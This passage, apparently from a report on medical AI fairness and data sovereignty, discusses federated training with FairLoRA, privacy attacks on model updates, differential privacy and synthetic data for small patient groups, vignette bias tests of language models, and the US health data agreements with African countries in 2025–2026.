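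They also propose a training method, FairLoRA. It starts from CLIP, a general image model, and leaves its original internal numbers fixed. Training adds a small correction to some layers:

ΔW = U × S_g × V

U and V are tables of numbers that are the same for all patients and define a few possible adjustments to the model. S_g sets how strongly each adjustment applies to group g. Training on an X-ray of a Black patient changes U, V and the settings for Black patients, but not the settings for anyone else. The server then averages each part across the sites, so a hospital with few Black patients can benefit from the settings learned at other hospitals.

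This worked well on the chest X-rays. The table compares the AUC for patients in the MIMIC-CXR half with that of PromptFL, which adjusts only the text prompt given to CLIP.

| Method | Black patients | White patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | 70.9% | 81.7% | 10.8 points |
| FairLoRA | 82.3% | 85.6% | 3.3 points |

Both groups gained, and Black patients gained more. But the chest experiments did not include ordinary federated averaging of a whole model, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the fairness method.

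The results on eye images were less clear. Averaged over the three sites, FairLoRA had the highest AUC for detecting glaucoma and the best score on a measure that combines accuracy with equality between groups. But at the third site, its AUC for Black patients was 71.0%, compared with 73.2% for PromptFL, while its AUC for White patients was almost 4 points higher than PromptFL's. The gap in sensitivity between racial groups there was 28 points with FairLoRA and 10 with PromptFL. The combined measure starts from overall accuracy, so a model can raise its score partly by becoming more accurate for the majority group.

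FairLoRA also requires a label for each patient's group, and it handles only one attribute at a time. When Li and colleagues withheld race from the trained model, its AUC on three-dimensional eye scans fell by only half a point. But training still requires the group labels, which many hospitals don't record.

### What model updates can reveal

A hospital that keeps its records at home can still reveal patient data through the model changes it shares. For example, a simple model might estimate a patient's risk p from a list of measurements x. If the true diagnosis is y (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) and the hospital trains the model on that one patient, the change to the model's weights is proportional to (p − y) × x, and the change to its constant term is proportional to p − y. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second to recover the patient's measurements x.

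Real updates mix many patients and several rounds of local training, which makes it much harder to reconstruct patient data from them. Even so, researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from updates based on small batches. A clinic with few patients is more exposed than a large hospital because each patient accounts for more of its update.

An attacker may also try to work out whether a particular person's records were in the training data. If hospitals are training a model only on cancer patients, that alone would reveal the person's diagnosis. Yesmin (2026) reports in *FairHealth* that such guesses were right 56.3% of the time with ordinary federated learning and 51.1% when hospitals encrypted their updates and sent only the largest changes, compared with 50% for random guessing. These figures come from a developer describing her own software, and a low average can hide a few patients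 who are easy to identify.

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Suppose hospital A's update is 3 and hospital B's is 5. They agree on a secret random number, say 100. A adds it and sends 103, B subtracts it and sends −95, and the server gets the correct total of 8 without learning either update. With many hospitals, each pair agrees on its own random number.

Secure aggregation doesn't protect two partners from each other, since either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The Amsterdam–England, German–Dutch and London–Bangkok federations each had two sites. It also makes a damaged or malicious update harder to notice, although the organisers can still ask each hospital for its accuracy scores, which is how Pati's team found Site 48. And it doesn't stop anyone from extracting information from the finished model.

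Differentially private training protects the finished model. The hospital limits how much any one patient's data can change the model, a step called clipping, and then adds random noise, with the amount depending on the privacy parameter epsilon.

### Whether private training costs small groups more

Clipping can work against patients whom the model serves badly, because their records would change it the most. Suppose a batch contains 95 majority patients, whose records each lower one of the model's internal numbers by 0.1, and five minority patients, whose records each raise it by 4. The total change is +10.5, so the model shifts towards the minority. If the hospital clips each patient's effect at 1, the total becomes −9.5 + 5 = −4.5, and the model shifts away from the minority. The noise adds to the problem, because five patients can't outweigh it as easily as 95 can.

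In 2019 Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that private training reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups, including darker-skinned people in a model that classified gender from faces. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested private training on chest X-rays and intensive care records in 2021. Accuracy fell steeply, and predictions depended disproportionately on the largest demographic groups.

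A larger medical imaging study, reported in 2024 by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, was more reassuring. They trained models on more than 190,000 chest X-rays from a German university hospital. At an epsilon of about 8, private training lowered the average AUC by roughly 2 points and largely did not widen the gaps by age or sex. However, they saw signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and some subgroups.

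These results are compatible, because noise matters less when the dataset and the groups within it are large. Men and women are both large groups in a collection of 190,000 X-rays, so the German result is weak evidence of how noise would affect an ethnic minority with a few hundred patients, or a clinic in Senegal with 98 X-rays.

A weaker privacy guarantee may be a reasonable compromise for some projects. Ziller and colleagues found in 2024 that private training with an enormous epsilon, which provides almost no formal guarantee, still stopped known attacks from reconstructing medical images, with very little loss of accuracy. It might not stop future attacks. If the hospitals agree to an unprotected run, a federation could train the model with and without privacy protection and compare sensitivity in each subgroup before choosing an epsilon.

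### Who owns the finished model

Federated learning keeps records at the institutions that hold them, but the server has a copy of the model, which is the most valuable product of the training. In the African project, some institutions were reluctant to share even model updates because they feared losing control over their data. A hospital that keeps its X-rays but has to buy back the model trained on them has only part of the control that data sovereignty is meant to provide.

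Training a model this way doesn't settle who owns it. Copyright law in many countries is unclear about whether anyone can own a model's internal numbers, so control depends largely on contracts and on who holds the files. Pati's team released their brain tumour model publicly, which means the Nigerian hospitals can use it, but so can anyone else, and no contributor can charge for it. BloodCounts! expects more interest from companies, and its software keeps studies separate so that participants in one can't access the model from another.

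The institution that runs the server also has power over the process. In the system Garcia-Dias and colleagues built, a central hub stores the models and results, and each hospital decides whether to join each project. Until September 2026, administrators at the hub could record a hospital's approval themselves. The new version requires permission from the hospital's side, but the London–Bangkok run used the old one. An alternative called Swarm Learning has no permanent server. The sites take turns combining the updates, so no single institution has the central role, though a small clinic may find it harder to run.

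Partners should settle ownership before the first round of training, while a hospital can still refuse to take part. The contract could give every site a permanent free copy and require every site to agree before anyone sells a licence. If it divides income by number of patients, the hospital with 5,000 patients will again get 5%, however much its unusual patients improved the model. The partners could instead retrain without each hospital in turn and see how much worse the model becomes, but that is expensive, and Pati and colleagues say the field still needs a general way to measure each site's contribution. A poor country might still gain more from a promise to fix the model's faults than from a share of the income.

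## Synthetic records and written test cases in place of patient data

EU law lets companies and hospitals use sensitive patient data to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Synthetic data consists of artificial records produced by a model that has learned the patterns of real ones. If fairness tests were accurate on synthetic X-rays, a hospital could send those abroad and keep its patients' X-rays at home. People who test language models can also write the test cases themselves.

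### How to make a synthetic dataset

The model that produces the records is a generator. A hospital would use one in four steps:

1. It fits the generator to real patient records.
2. It draws as many artificial records from the generator as it needs.
3. It checks whether they are realistic and whether they reveal anything about real patients.
4. It releases the artificial records and keeps the real ones.

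Many generators of tabular patient data measure how often characteristics such as age and diagnosis occur together, then produce records with similar frequencies. Most recent image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. Users can request images of a particular kind of patient. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) adapted Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make chest CT scans from prompts that state the patient's age and sex and whether the scan shows COVID-19.

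A synthetic CT scan can look realistic but show the wrong kind of patient. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this by training separate classifiers for COVID-19, sex and age. The COVID-19 classifier agreed with the prompts almost perfectly, and the sex classifier agreed about 85% of the time. The age classifier picked the requested age group only 33–37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five groups. Some of these errors are probably the classifier's, because age may be hard to see on a CT scan. But a test that compares age groups is unreliable if the images don't show patients of the requested ages.

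Generators can also memorise patients' data and reproduce it almost unchanged. A hospital can test for this by holding back some real records from training and checking whether the synthetic records resemble the training records more closely than the held-back ones. An attacker can use the same difference to work out whether the training data included a particular person, which is called membership inference. *SoK*, a survey of synthetic image generation, measures privacy risk by the success of such attacks, but a low average can hide a few patients with rare diseases who are easy to detect.

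### Why small groups come out worst

A synthetic-data generator learns least about the groups with the least data, which are usually the groups a fairness test is meant to check. Suppose tuberculosis software detects 90% of cases in HIV-negative people and 70% in people with HIV, whose X-rays often look different. A generator trained on few X-rays from people with HIV might make 60% of their synthetic X-rays look like those of HIV-negative people. The measured sensitivity for people with HIV would then be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, and the measured gap would be 8 points instead of 20.

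The error can also go the other way. If the generator produces unrealistic X-rays for a small group, the software may miss disease in them and look biased when it isn't. Making more images does not correct either error. With 100,000 synthetic X-rays of people with HIV, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 12 points too high.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how much worse generators do for smaller groups. They used nearly 490,000 records from an American census survey, not health data, and the records covered about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each pair of characteristics, they compared how often each combination appeared in the real and synthetic data. The table shows what share of the synthetic records would have to change, on average,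 for these frequencies to match. The figures are for AIM, the generator that did best overall.

| How the team used AIM | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator for everyone | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| A separate generator for each group | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Separate generators with strong privacy protection | 2.6% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 8.5% |

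A single generator tends to learn relationships that fit the majority. Using a separate generator for each group removed most of the difference here, but the data included roughly 45,000 Black people. A generator trained on 50 patients from one minority would have very little data to learn from.

### Rare patients and privacy noise

The last row of the table shows results with differential privacy, whose noise again harmed the small groups most. Rare patients are therefore hard both to protect and to represent. If only one patient in a dataset has a certain disease, the generator can produce something close to that patient's record or leave the disease out. Developers who want a fairer dataset often repeat records from small groups during training, which makes the generator more likely to memorise them. Under differential privacy, repeating a record ten times multiplies its epsilon by ten,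 which can make a useful guarantee almost worthless. *PFGuard*, by Kim, Roh and colleagues, proposes a generator designed to address this conflict between boosting minority records for fairness and suppressing them for privacy.

Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?*, studied how private synthetic data affects the fairness of models trained on it. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, cite that study as evidence that private synthetic images can widen gaps between subgroups. In their own experiments on tabular data, stronger privacy made models less accurate but not always more biased.

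The choice of generator strongly affects fairness. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) compares four generators. Three often made models less fair, while the fourth, MST, gave results close to those with real data. But when Andrey and colleagues tested MST on census data, its error was about 16% for Black people and 7–8% for white people at every privacy level they tried. MST records only a few relationships between characteristics, which may be enough for one dataset but not another.

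Group size only partly explains how much performance each group loses when synthetic data is generated with privacy protection. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic faces generated from two photo collections, then tested them on real faces. In the more varied collection, the average AUC was 87% without privacy protection, 60% at an epsilon of 10 and 51% at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 10, rarer groups clearly lost more, but some large groups, such as people in their twenties, also lost over 20% of their AUC. At an epsilon of 1, the link with group size disappeared, probably because the classifiers were hardly better than guessing for any group. In the other collection, group size predicted very little of the loss at either level.

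### Synthetic images for training

Synthetic data is safer to use for training than for testing, because testing the trained model on real patients can still reveal problems caused by the generator's errors. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, added generated images to real training images and tested the resulting models on real images. On chest X-rays from a dataset not used in training, the added images narrowed the gap in AUC between men and women by 45%.

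The improvement was larger for skin disease. The team limited the less common sex to 100 training images and tested the model on Australian patients. Synthetic images raised its sensitivity for dangerous skin conditions by a relative 64% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. However, the generator had also learned from Australian images without diagnoses, so images still had to cross a border, though Australian doctors did not have to label them for training.

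*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) introduces RoentGen-v2, a later generator that makes chest X-rays for a chosen age, sex and race. Models first trained on its images performed better and more fairly across five international datasets. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports further gains, including in the subgroups where models trained on RoentGen-v2's images had performed worst.

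Ibrahim and colleagues trained a COVID-19 model on 40,000 synthetic scan images, balanced by age and sex, and then on 585 real ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.52 in its worst subgroup, compared with 0.17 for a model trained on 58,499 real images. They say this approach needs 100 times less real data. But their generator was trained on 62,829 other real images, so the reduction applies only to someone who can get a generator that another hospital has already trained.

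Ktena and colleagues write that synthetic data should only complement the collection of real data, and that developers should evaluate models rigorously on real data. That rules out relying on generated images for the fairness test itself.

### Synthetic test sets

Some researchers think synthetic data can also improve the fairness test itself. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that auditors use private synthetic data in place of real records. Pereira and colleagues had already warned that a model's results on such data can differ from its results on real data.

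In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) make the best case for synthetic tests. They fitted a generator to a small real test set, used it to produce many more records of each small subgroup, and ran the model on those. This can work even though the generator adds no new patients, because it can learn from everyone in the test set how, say, age and blood pressure relate to a disease, and apply that to a subgroup with few members.

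The team tried this on five medical and financial datasets and compared the results with a much larger set of real records. For subgroups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error in estimated accuracy was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set. If these figures are percentage points, as they appear to be, even the synthetic estimates were far too imprecise to detect a 5-point gap.

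They also tried to predict how models trained on American cancer patients would do in Britain. They gave the generator the distribution of some characteristics among British patients, and it filled in the rest from American patterns. The estimated accuracy was off by 2 points on average, compared with 26 points when they simply used American test data. This result is attractive for data sovereignty because a country might need to share only a few summary figures.

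However, the method assumes that the other patterns are the same in both countries. In the intensive care data from Boston and Dresden, high albumin was associated with a lower risk of death at one hospital and a higher risk at the other. A generator trained on the Boston data would get this relationship wrong for Dresden, even with perfect figures on the Dresden patients' ages and albumin levels. The same assumption is risky for a minority within one country, because fairness tests are often meant to find such differences. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when a group has very few real records.

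In 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea on images. They ran COVID-19 models on synthetic scans, a small real test set and a large real test set, and treated the results from the large set as correct. The table shows the average error on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

| Images of the subgroup in the small real set | Error with synthetic scans | Error with the small real set |
|---|---|---|
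| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.18 | 0.07 |

So synthetic scans did better for small subgroups and worse for large ones. They also gave the correct ranking of the seven subgroups that could be compared, which the small real set did not.

This comparison supports synthetic tests less strongly than it appears to, because it was not independent. The two real sets together came from 933 patients, and scans from 644 of them had trained the generator. The synthetic test therefore drew on 644 patients, while the small real test drew on only 187. A hospital with scans from 644 patients could test the model on those scans directly. Each patient supplied about 90 images, so 1,500 images represent only about 17 people.

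### Changing only the patient's identity

Language models take text as input, so a tester can write a short case, called a vignette, and change only the patient's identity. If the model's advice consistently differs between versions, the change in identity must be the reason.

The largest test of this kind, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and asked about triage, further tests, treatment and mental health. The models produced 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. Half the cases were real, according to TechTarget, so the test still used some patient data.

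UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. They offered patients labelled as rich more advanced scans. Prompts intended to reduce the bias did so in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, one of the models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the patterns remained after a correction for the large number of comparisons.

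Newer models are not necessarily fairer. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures.

Testers elsewhere can choose the identities that matter in their own country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* describes a test of three Chinese models by varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. One model, Qwen, was more likely to suggest transferring uninsured patients and recommended less pain medication for women. Another, Baichuan, tended to leave out ethnic minorities when it wrote teaching cases. Anyone who uses a language model to write test vignettes should therefore check which patient groups appear in them.

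Vignettes are cheap, and a test can use only invented patients. For *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) created 100 emergency cases, each with a neutral version and 33 variants. Tests can also be fairly small, because the versions being compared describe the same illness. Suppose a model sees 500 cases, each with a rich and a poor version of the patient, and recommends urgent care only for the rich patient in 8% of cases and only for the poor one in 3%. The standard error of this 5-point difference is √[(0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05²) / 500], or 1.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

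### What identical cases cannot show

A model can treat identical cases alike and still be less accurate for one group of real patients. Suppose a model ignores sex and detects 90% of heart attacks with typical symptoms and 60% of those with atypical symptoms. If 20% of men's heart attacks and 40% of women's are atypical, its sensitivity is 84% for men and 78% for women. Swapping "man" for "woman" in a written test case would not reveal this gap, because the gap comes from differences in symptoms, which the swap leaves unchanged.

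Different treatment is sometimes justified. In Uganda, men had tuberculosis four times as often as women, so a doctor could reasonably suspect it more in a man than in a woman with the same X-ray. Omar's team accounted for this by comparing the models' answers with what doctors would recommend, as testers always should.

Vignettes also state a patient's identity more plainly than most hospital notes do. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) describes a subtler test, which adds positive or negative details to patients' descriptions and checks whether the triage score changes. The test is more realistic because it uses emergency records from the MIMIC databases, but that means it still relies on patient data. None of these methods transfers easily to X-ray software, because nobody can change only the patient's sex in an X-ray.

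### Questions from African countries

A model could treat every patient alike and still know too little about a particular country's diseases and medicines. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) compiled the medical questions in *AfriMed-QA* to test for this gap. *KGARevion* (2024) describes the set as 15,275 questions in 32 specialties, from more than 500 contributors in 16 African countries. Many but not all of the contributors are clinicians, and the questions are a mix of multiple-choice and open-ended.

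*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists ten scores on the multiple-choice part, from 67% to 86%, so some models did much better than others. The scores don't show whether a model serves African patients worse than European ones, because that would require comparing them with scores on European questions of the same difficulty.

Despite its size, the set also has only about 30 questions for each specialty in each country if divided evenly, and a score of 80% on 30 questions has a margin of error of 14 points. *KGARevion* argues that its own model could not have seen the answers, since they came from sources that were not online. That protection ended when the team released the dataset, because developers can now train on it.

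Still, AfriMed-QA uses knowledge from African health workers instead of their patients' records. A model that fails its questions on malaria should not advise patients in Lagos, but a model that passes would still need a test in a real clinic, where patients describe their symptoms badly and there is no list of possible answers.

### Checking a synthetic test against real patients

A synthetic test can be trusted if it shows the same fairness gaps as a test on real patients whose records were not used to train the generator or the models being tested. Researchers should compare the gaps directly, because a synthetic test could give the right overall accuracy and still miss a problem in one subgroup. They should include several models, some with known faults, to see whether the test reveals real gaps without producing false ones. They should also check that it measures the gaps better than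 the small real test set a hospital would otherwise use.

This takes a lot of real data. If the true sensitivities are 90% and 85%, measuring the gap to within 2 points either way requires this many patients with the disease in each subgroup:

n = 1.96² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.02² ≈ 2,089

That is about three times the 683 needed to detect the gap, so validating a synthetic dataset for a single test makes no sense, though it could be worthwhile if regulators then used the dataset to test dozens of products. Hospitals could run the comparison on their own computers and send out only the counts. They would have to repeat the comparison for a new disease or country, and probably for very different software.

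If a group has too few patients to test a medical AI on, it also has too few to check whether synthetic records represent the group accurately. Researchers could instead take a large group, such as men, and leave all but 50 of them out of the generator's training data. They could then compare the synthetic men with the thousands of real men left out. This would show how well the generator can represent a group from 50 patients, although a real minority may differ from the majority in ways that men do not differ from women.

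For vignettes, the equivalent check is to run the language model on real notes inside a hospital and compare its advice with what turned out to be wrong with each patient. If the model makes more mistakes for the same groups it treated differently in the vignettes, vignettes could provide an early warning with little effort.

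## The dispute over data in the United States health agreements of 2025 and 2026

Since December 2025 the United States has made health aid to dozens of countries depend partly on access to their health data. The agreements concern aid and disease surveillance, not fairness tests of AI, but they affect what data governments will agree to share. A health ministry that has just fought over one foreign request for data will probably be more suspicious of the next. The agreements are also an example of a government requesting data when it can withhold medicine from a country that refuses.

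ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, writes that a whole country's health data could be very valuable for training AI models. The reporters give this as their own assessment and quote no term in any agreement that provides for this use.

### What the United States asks for

The State Department launched its America First Global Health Strategy in September 2025, after the Trump administration had dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency. Under the strategy, American funding falls over about five years while the partner government's spending rises. Each country signs a memorandum of understanding, and the State Department also seeks two separate agreements, one on data and one on specimens (samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences). *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, shows that 36 countries had signed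 a memorandum by October 2026, 25 of them in Africa.

In its templates, the State Department asked countries to provide data and specimens for 25 years, although the funding lasts five years at most. Public Citizen's *“America First” Global Health Agreements* compared nine memoranda with the template and found that every country whose terms are known had shortened the period for specimens, and most had shortened it for data, usually to five, seven or ten years. Rwanda's agreement still runs for 25 years, according to a comparison of seven agreements by Human Rights Watch (2026).

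### Uganda's nine data systems

On 10 December 2025, Uganda signed a health agreement worth up to $1.72 billion over five years. The U.S. Government and Government of Uganda's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes Uganda the owner of the data and gives a joint committee oversight of the sharing. It limits sharing to seven years, the last two for remaining reports, and requires compliance with Uganda's data protection law. The United States also plans to spend $113 million on Uganda's data systems.

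The separate data agreement, which ProPublica obtained, gives American officials and their contractors direct, real-time access to nine national systems, through logins or another secure route. These include the central store of health information, laboratory data, community health workers' data and the electronic patient records system. But Uganda is to share only aggregated data with all identifying information removed, for delivering and auditing health services. Sensitive personal data may leave the systems only if the patients consent, an international health emergency requires it, and nothing else would be quick and accurate enough.

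These provisions are compatible only if the logins show totals without the underlying records. A dashboard can be limited in this way, but the records system may not be, so patients' privacy depends heavily on how Uganda's technicians set up each account. Kenya's agreement handles this more carefully. According to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*, the two governments must list the systems, the kinds of data, the authorised users and what each user may see.

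Aggregated data can also identify people if the groups are small. Uganda's memorandum gives a baseline of 3,277 new HIV diagnoses among infants in a year. If 1,500 clinics reported these diagnoses every month, the average report would count 0.18 babies (3,277 / (1,500 × 12)). If the cases were spread evenly, about nine in ten of the reports with any cases would describe a single baby, whose family the neighbours might recognise. National totals would carry almost no such risk.

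Audits are probably the weakest point in the promise that Americans will see only totals. An auditor checking a clinic's count of HIV patients normally has to look at the records it came from. Uganda's memorandum allows audits at three days' notice and unannounced spot checks at up to 5% of health facilities. All seven agreements that Human Rights Watch examined also give the United States access to data to check that none of its money pays for abortions. Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia promise "any data" for this purpose, without explicit privacy safeguards, and Mozambique and Liberia have no comprehensive data protection law.

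### The American case

State Department spokesperson Tommy Pigott told ProPublica that under the agreements, countries share "only the same kinds of aggregated, de-identified data" that they have shared for years to fight HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. He said that the sharing complies with each country's laws and that the United States receives no personally identifiable information. Susan Burns, an American diplomat in Nairobi, told Semafor that the agreement with Kenya just puts existing policies on paper.

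A donor also has good reasons to check what its money buys. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States withdrew $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over what it called "systemic theft" of donated medicines. The old arrangement was wasteful too, because PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had built its own data systems alongside those of national governments. Paying for a country's own system instead should leave the country better off when American support ends.

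However, Uganda's agreement changes how Americans reach "the same kinds of data". PEPFAR kept anonymised data in systems separate from government health records, whereas the agreement gives Americans direct access to the government's systems. The data may well be no more sensitive than before, but a mistake with a login could now expose far more of it.

### What the countries get in return

In the short term, the agreements give countries money for medicines, laboratories and health workers, which saves lives. But they provide less money than before. An analyst at the charity Partners in Health calculated for ProPublica that by 2030 Uganda will receive 45% less American health funding than it did when President Trump returned to office.

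Countries are much less certain to benefit from the specimens they share. Zimba (2026) reports in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* that the published agreements commit countries to send specimens and related data within five days of a request, and allow the United States to pass them to as many as ten American companies or other organisations. If one of these organisations develops a treatment, the country that supplied the specimen may buy the treatment only after the United States has met its own needs, and only if funds are available.

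Of six specimen agreements that ProPublica reviewed, only Nigeria's commits the United States to arrange priority access and donations. Public Citizen found that only two of seven agreements guarantee that the country will be credited in publications, which is one of the first things researchers in poorer countries ask for when they share data. The State Department replies that every agreement includes terms on sharing benefits, which is true in a sense, but a promise to "prioritize" a country's request does not guarantee that it will receive anything if supplies run out.

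### Six countries, six outcomes

| Country | Response to the terms on data and specimens | American health aid |
|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Signed in December 2025, with seven years of access to nine systems | Up to $1.72 billion over five years |
| Kenya | Signed in December 2025, with seven years of aggregate data and no specimen agreement | $1.6 billion over five years, going ahead during a court case |
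| Zambia | Held out until October 2026 and had the disputed clauses removed | $1.52 billion over five years |
| Zimbabwe | Withdrew in February 2026 | Ended |
| Ghana | Withdrew | No agreement by October 2026 |
| Namibia | Rejected some clauses, according to local media | HIV funding to be phased out |

Zimbabwe lost the most in the dispute. It left talks on a $367 million package that its officials called "asymmetrical", according to allAfrica's *DR Congo Signs $1.2bn US Health Deal*. Government spokesperson Nick Mangwana said that Zimbabwe "would provide the raw materials for scientific discovery" without any assurance of getting the products. The same month, the American embassy said that it would begin winding down health aid, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in September the United States announced that it had ended all of this aid.

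The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, reports that Ghana, like Zimbabwe, withdrew over data and specimens. Namibia's case is less clear. The United States announced in September that it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV programme, but neither government publicly connected this with Namibia's objections.

Zambia did best, although its bargaining position seemed weak. Cullinan (2026) reports in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* that American money paid for 84% of the country's HIV programme in 2024. A leaked American memo proposed "demonstrating willingness to publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale". Zambia still refused to sign for ten months. The final agreement does not require Zambia to send specimens, and the health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that the clauses on individual health data had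 also been removed. The American contribution is $1.52 billion, compared with about $1 billion reported for the earlier draft, though the figures may cover different programmes.

Zambia limited the sharing to programme data and excluded patients' records and specimens, so headlines about the removal of the data clauses slightly overstate the change. Al Mouahidi (2026) reports in *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms* that the country will still share the information needed to monitor and evaluate the funded programmes. The United States will also pay to expand Zambia's data systems and connect its HIV, tuberculosis and malaria figures.

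### Copper and the Zambian agreement

It is hard to know how much of Zambia's success came from its stand on data, because the country is also Africa's second-largest copper producer. Human Rights Watch found that a leaked draft made the health agreement conditional on a separate compact, which *The New York Times* reported would require changes to how Zambia governs its minerals. Chilengi said that even the original draft had no clause on minerals. Both accounts could be literally correct, since the condition referred to another document.

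Zambian officials gave different accounts of the delay. In May 2026 the foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, called the data terms a violation of privacy but also alleged that the funding was being linked to access to minerals, which the American ambassador denied, as Al Mouahidi reports. In July the health ministry's director of infectious diseases blamed the delay on data and specimen sharing, not minerals, in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Lloyd Mulenga, M.B.Ch.B., Ph.D., on Zambia’s MOU talks* (2026). At the signing, Haimbe said that the health and minerals agreements had been separated, according to Cullinan. Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, notes that Zambia got better health terms than its neighbours but is still negotiating the minerals deal with the United States. Zambia may still have to make concessions on copper in return for those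 terms.

A country without copper should therefore be careful about copying Zambia. Zimbabwe raised much the same objections and lost everything.

### Kenya's agreement in court

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025, and published both its main agreement and its data agreement. Opponents, including Senator Okiya Omtatah, soon challenged the deal in the High Court over privacy and Parliament's role. Reports date the Court of Appeal's decision to let the agreement go ahead to both May and October 2026. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) explains why:

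- On 19 December 2025 the High Court suspended the agreement.
- On 11 January 2026 the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to lift the suspension, according to JURIST.
- On 12 May the Court of Appeal lifted it and said that its reasons would follow.
- In October the court gave its reasons and set aside the December orders until it hears the government's appeal.

In the October ruling, the latest reported, the judges did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional. They held that people who depend on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could die if it were stopped. The government had said the programme served about 1.4 million people.

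The judges were probably right, given the choice they faced, because a death is worse than a leaked diagnosis, even though a leak can't be undone. But the agreement forced that choice by combining medicines and data. If Kenya had signed separate agreements, a court could have paused the data sharing while the medicines kept arriving.

Kenya's terms are better than most. Devex reported that Kenya's government said it had not signed a specimen agreement and would share data on request only if regulators approved and the data related to American-supported work. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2026) reports that, under the data agreement, Kenya keeps sole ownership of the data, the United States may use it only for the purposes of the agreement, and Kenyan law prevails in a disagreement. These terms partly answer a criticism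 from Human Rights Watch, which found that the main agreement applies Kenyan law only to data shared for audits.

But Kenya promises to withhold individual records only "to the maximum extent practical", which allows exceptions. Maleche and colleagues also doubt that Kenya can check how the United States uses the data. They conclude that ownership without control is largely symbolic. Advocates of data sovereignty make the same complaint about countries that store data at home on servers run by foreigners. Two of the three authors work for KELIN, a Kenyan legal organisation that campaigns on health rights. In *Joint CSO Advocacy on Kenya USA Health Framework* (2025), KELIN and other groups recognised the potential value of the cooperation and asked for it to be lawful, transparent and inclusive.

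### Why secrecy helps the stronger side

The State Department negotiates with each country separately and has been slow to publish the agreements. In March 2026 it posted five online and removed them days later, after *The New York Times* reported the link between Zambia's aid and its minerals. Rwanda's and Liberia's agreements first became public through leaks. The department has since released more, but Kenya's is still the only data agreement on Public Citizen's list. When ProPublica requested the documents under freedom of information law, the department said it planned to provide them in September 2027. The department says it is protecting sensitive negotiations and will publish everything when they end.

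By then, publication will be too late to help anyone negotiate. A health minister who sees only the template may think that 25 years is the standard term, when the United States has accepted seven in its agreement with Uganda. After the Kenyan agreement caused an outcry, some later signatories obtained shorter terms and extra safeguards. This suggests that publicity helped them, though those governments might have bargained harder anyway.

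Secrecy has also made the agreements harder to defend at home. Two days before Kenya's agreement was signed, the Kenyan activist Nelson Amenya warned on social media that American officials would be able to see every HIV test and malaria case in the country. The post has had a million views. The warning was exaggerated, because the agreement promises only aggregate data, but Kenyans had no text to check it against at the time.

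Maleche and colleagues warn that people who fear surveillance may avoid HIV tests or treatment. They give no figures, and a drop in testing would be hard to attribute to the agreement while aid is also falling. The danger is plausible, since opt-outs in England nearly doubled in a month after bad publicity about GP records. Avoidance would also affect fairness tests, because people who stay away from clinics are missing from the data collected there.

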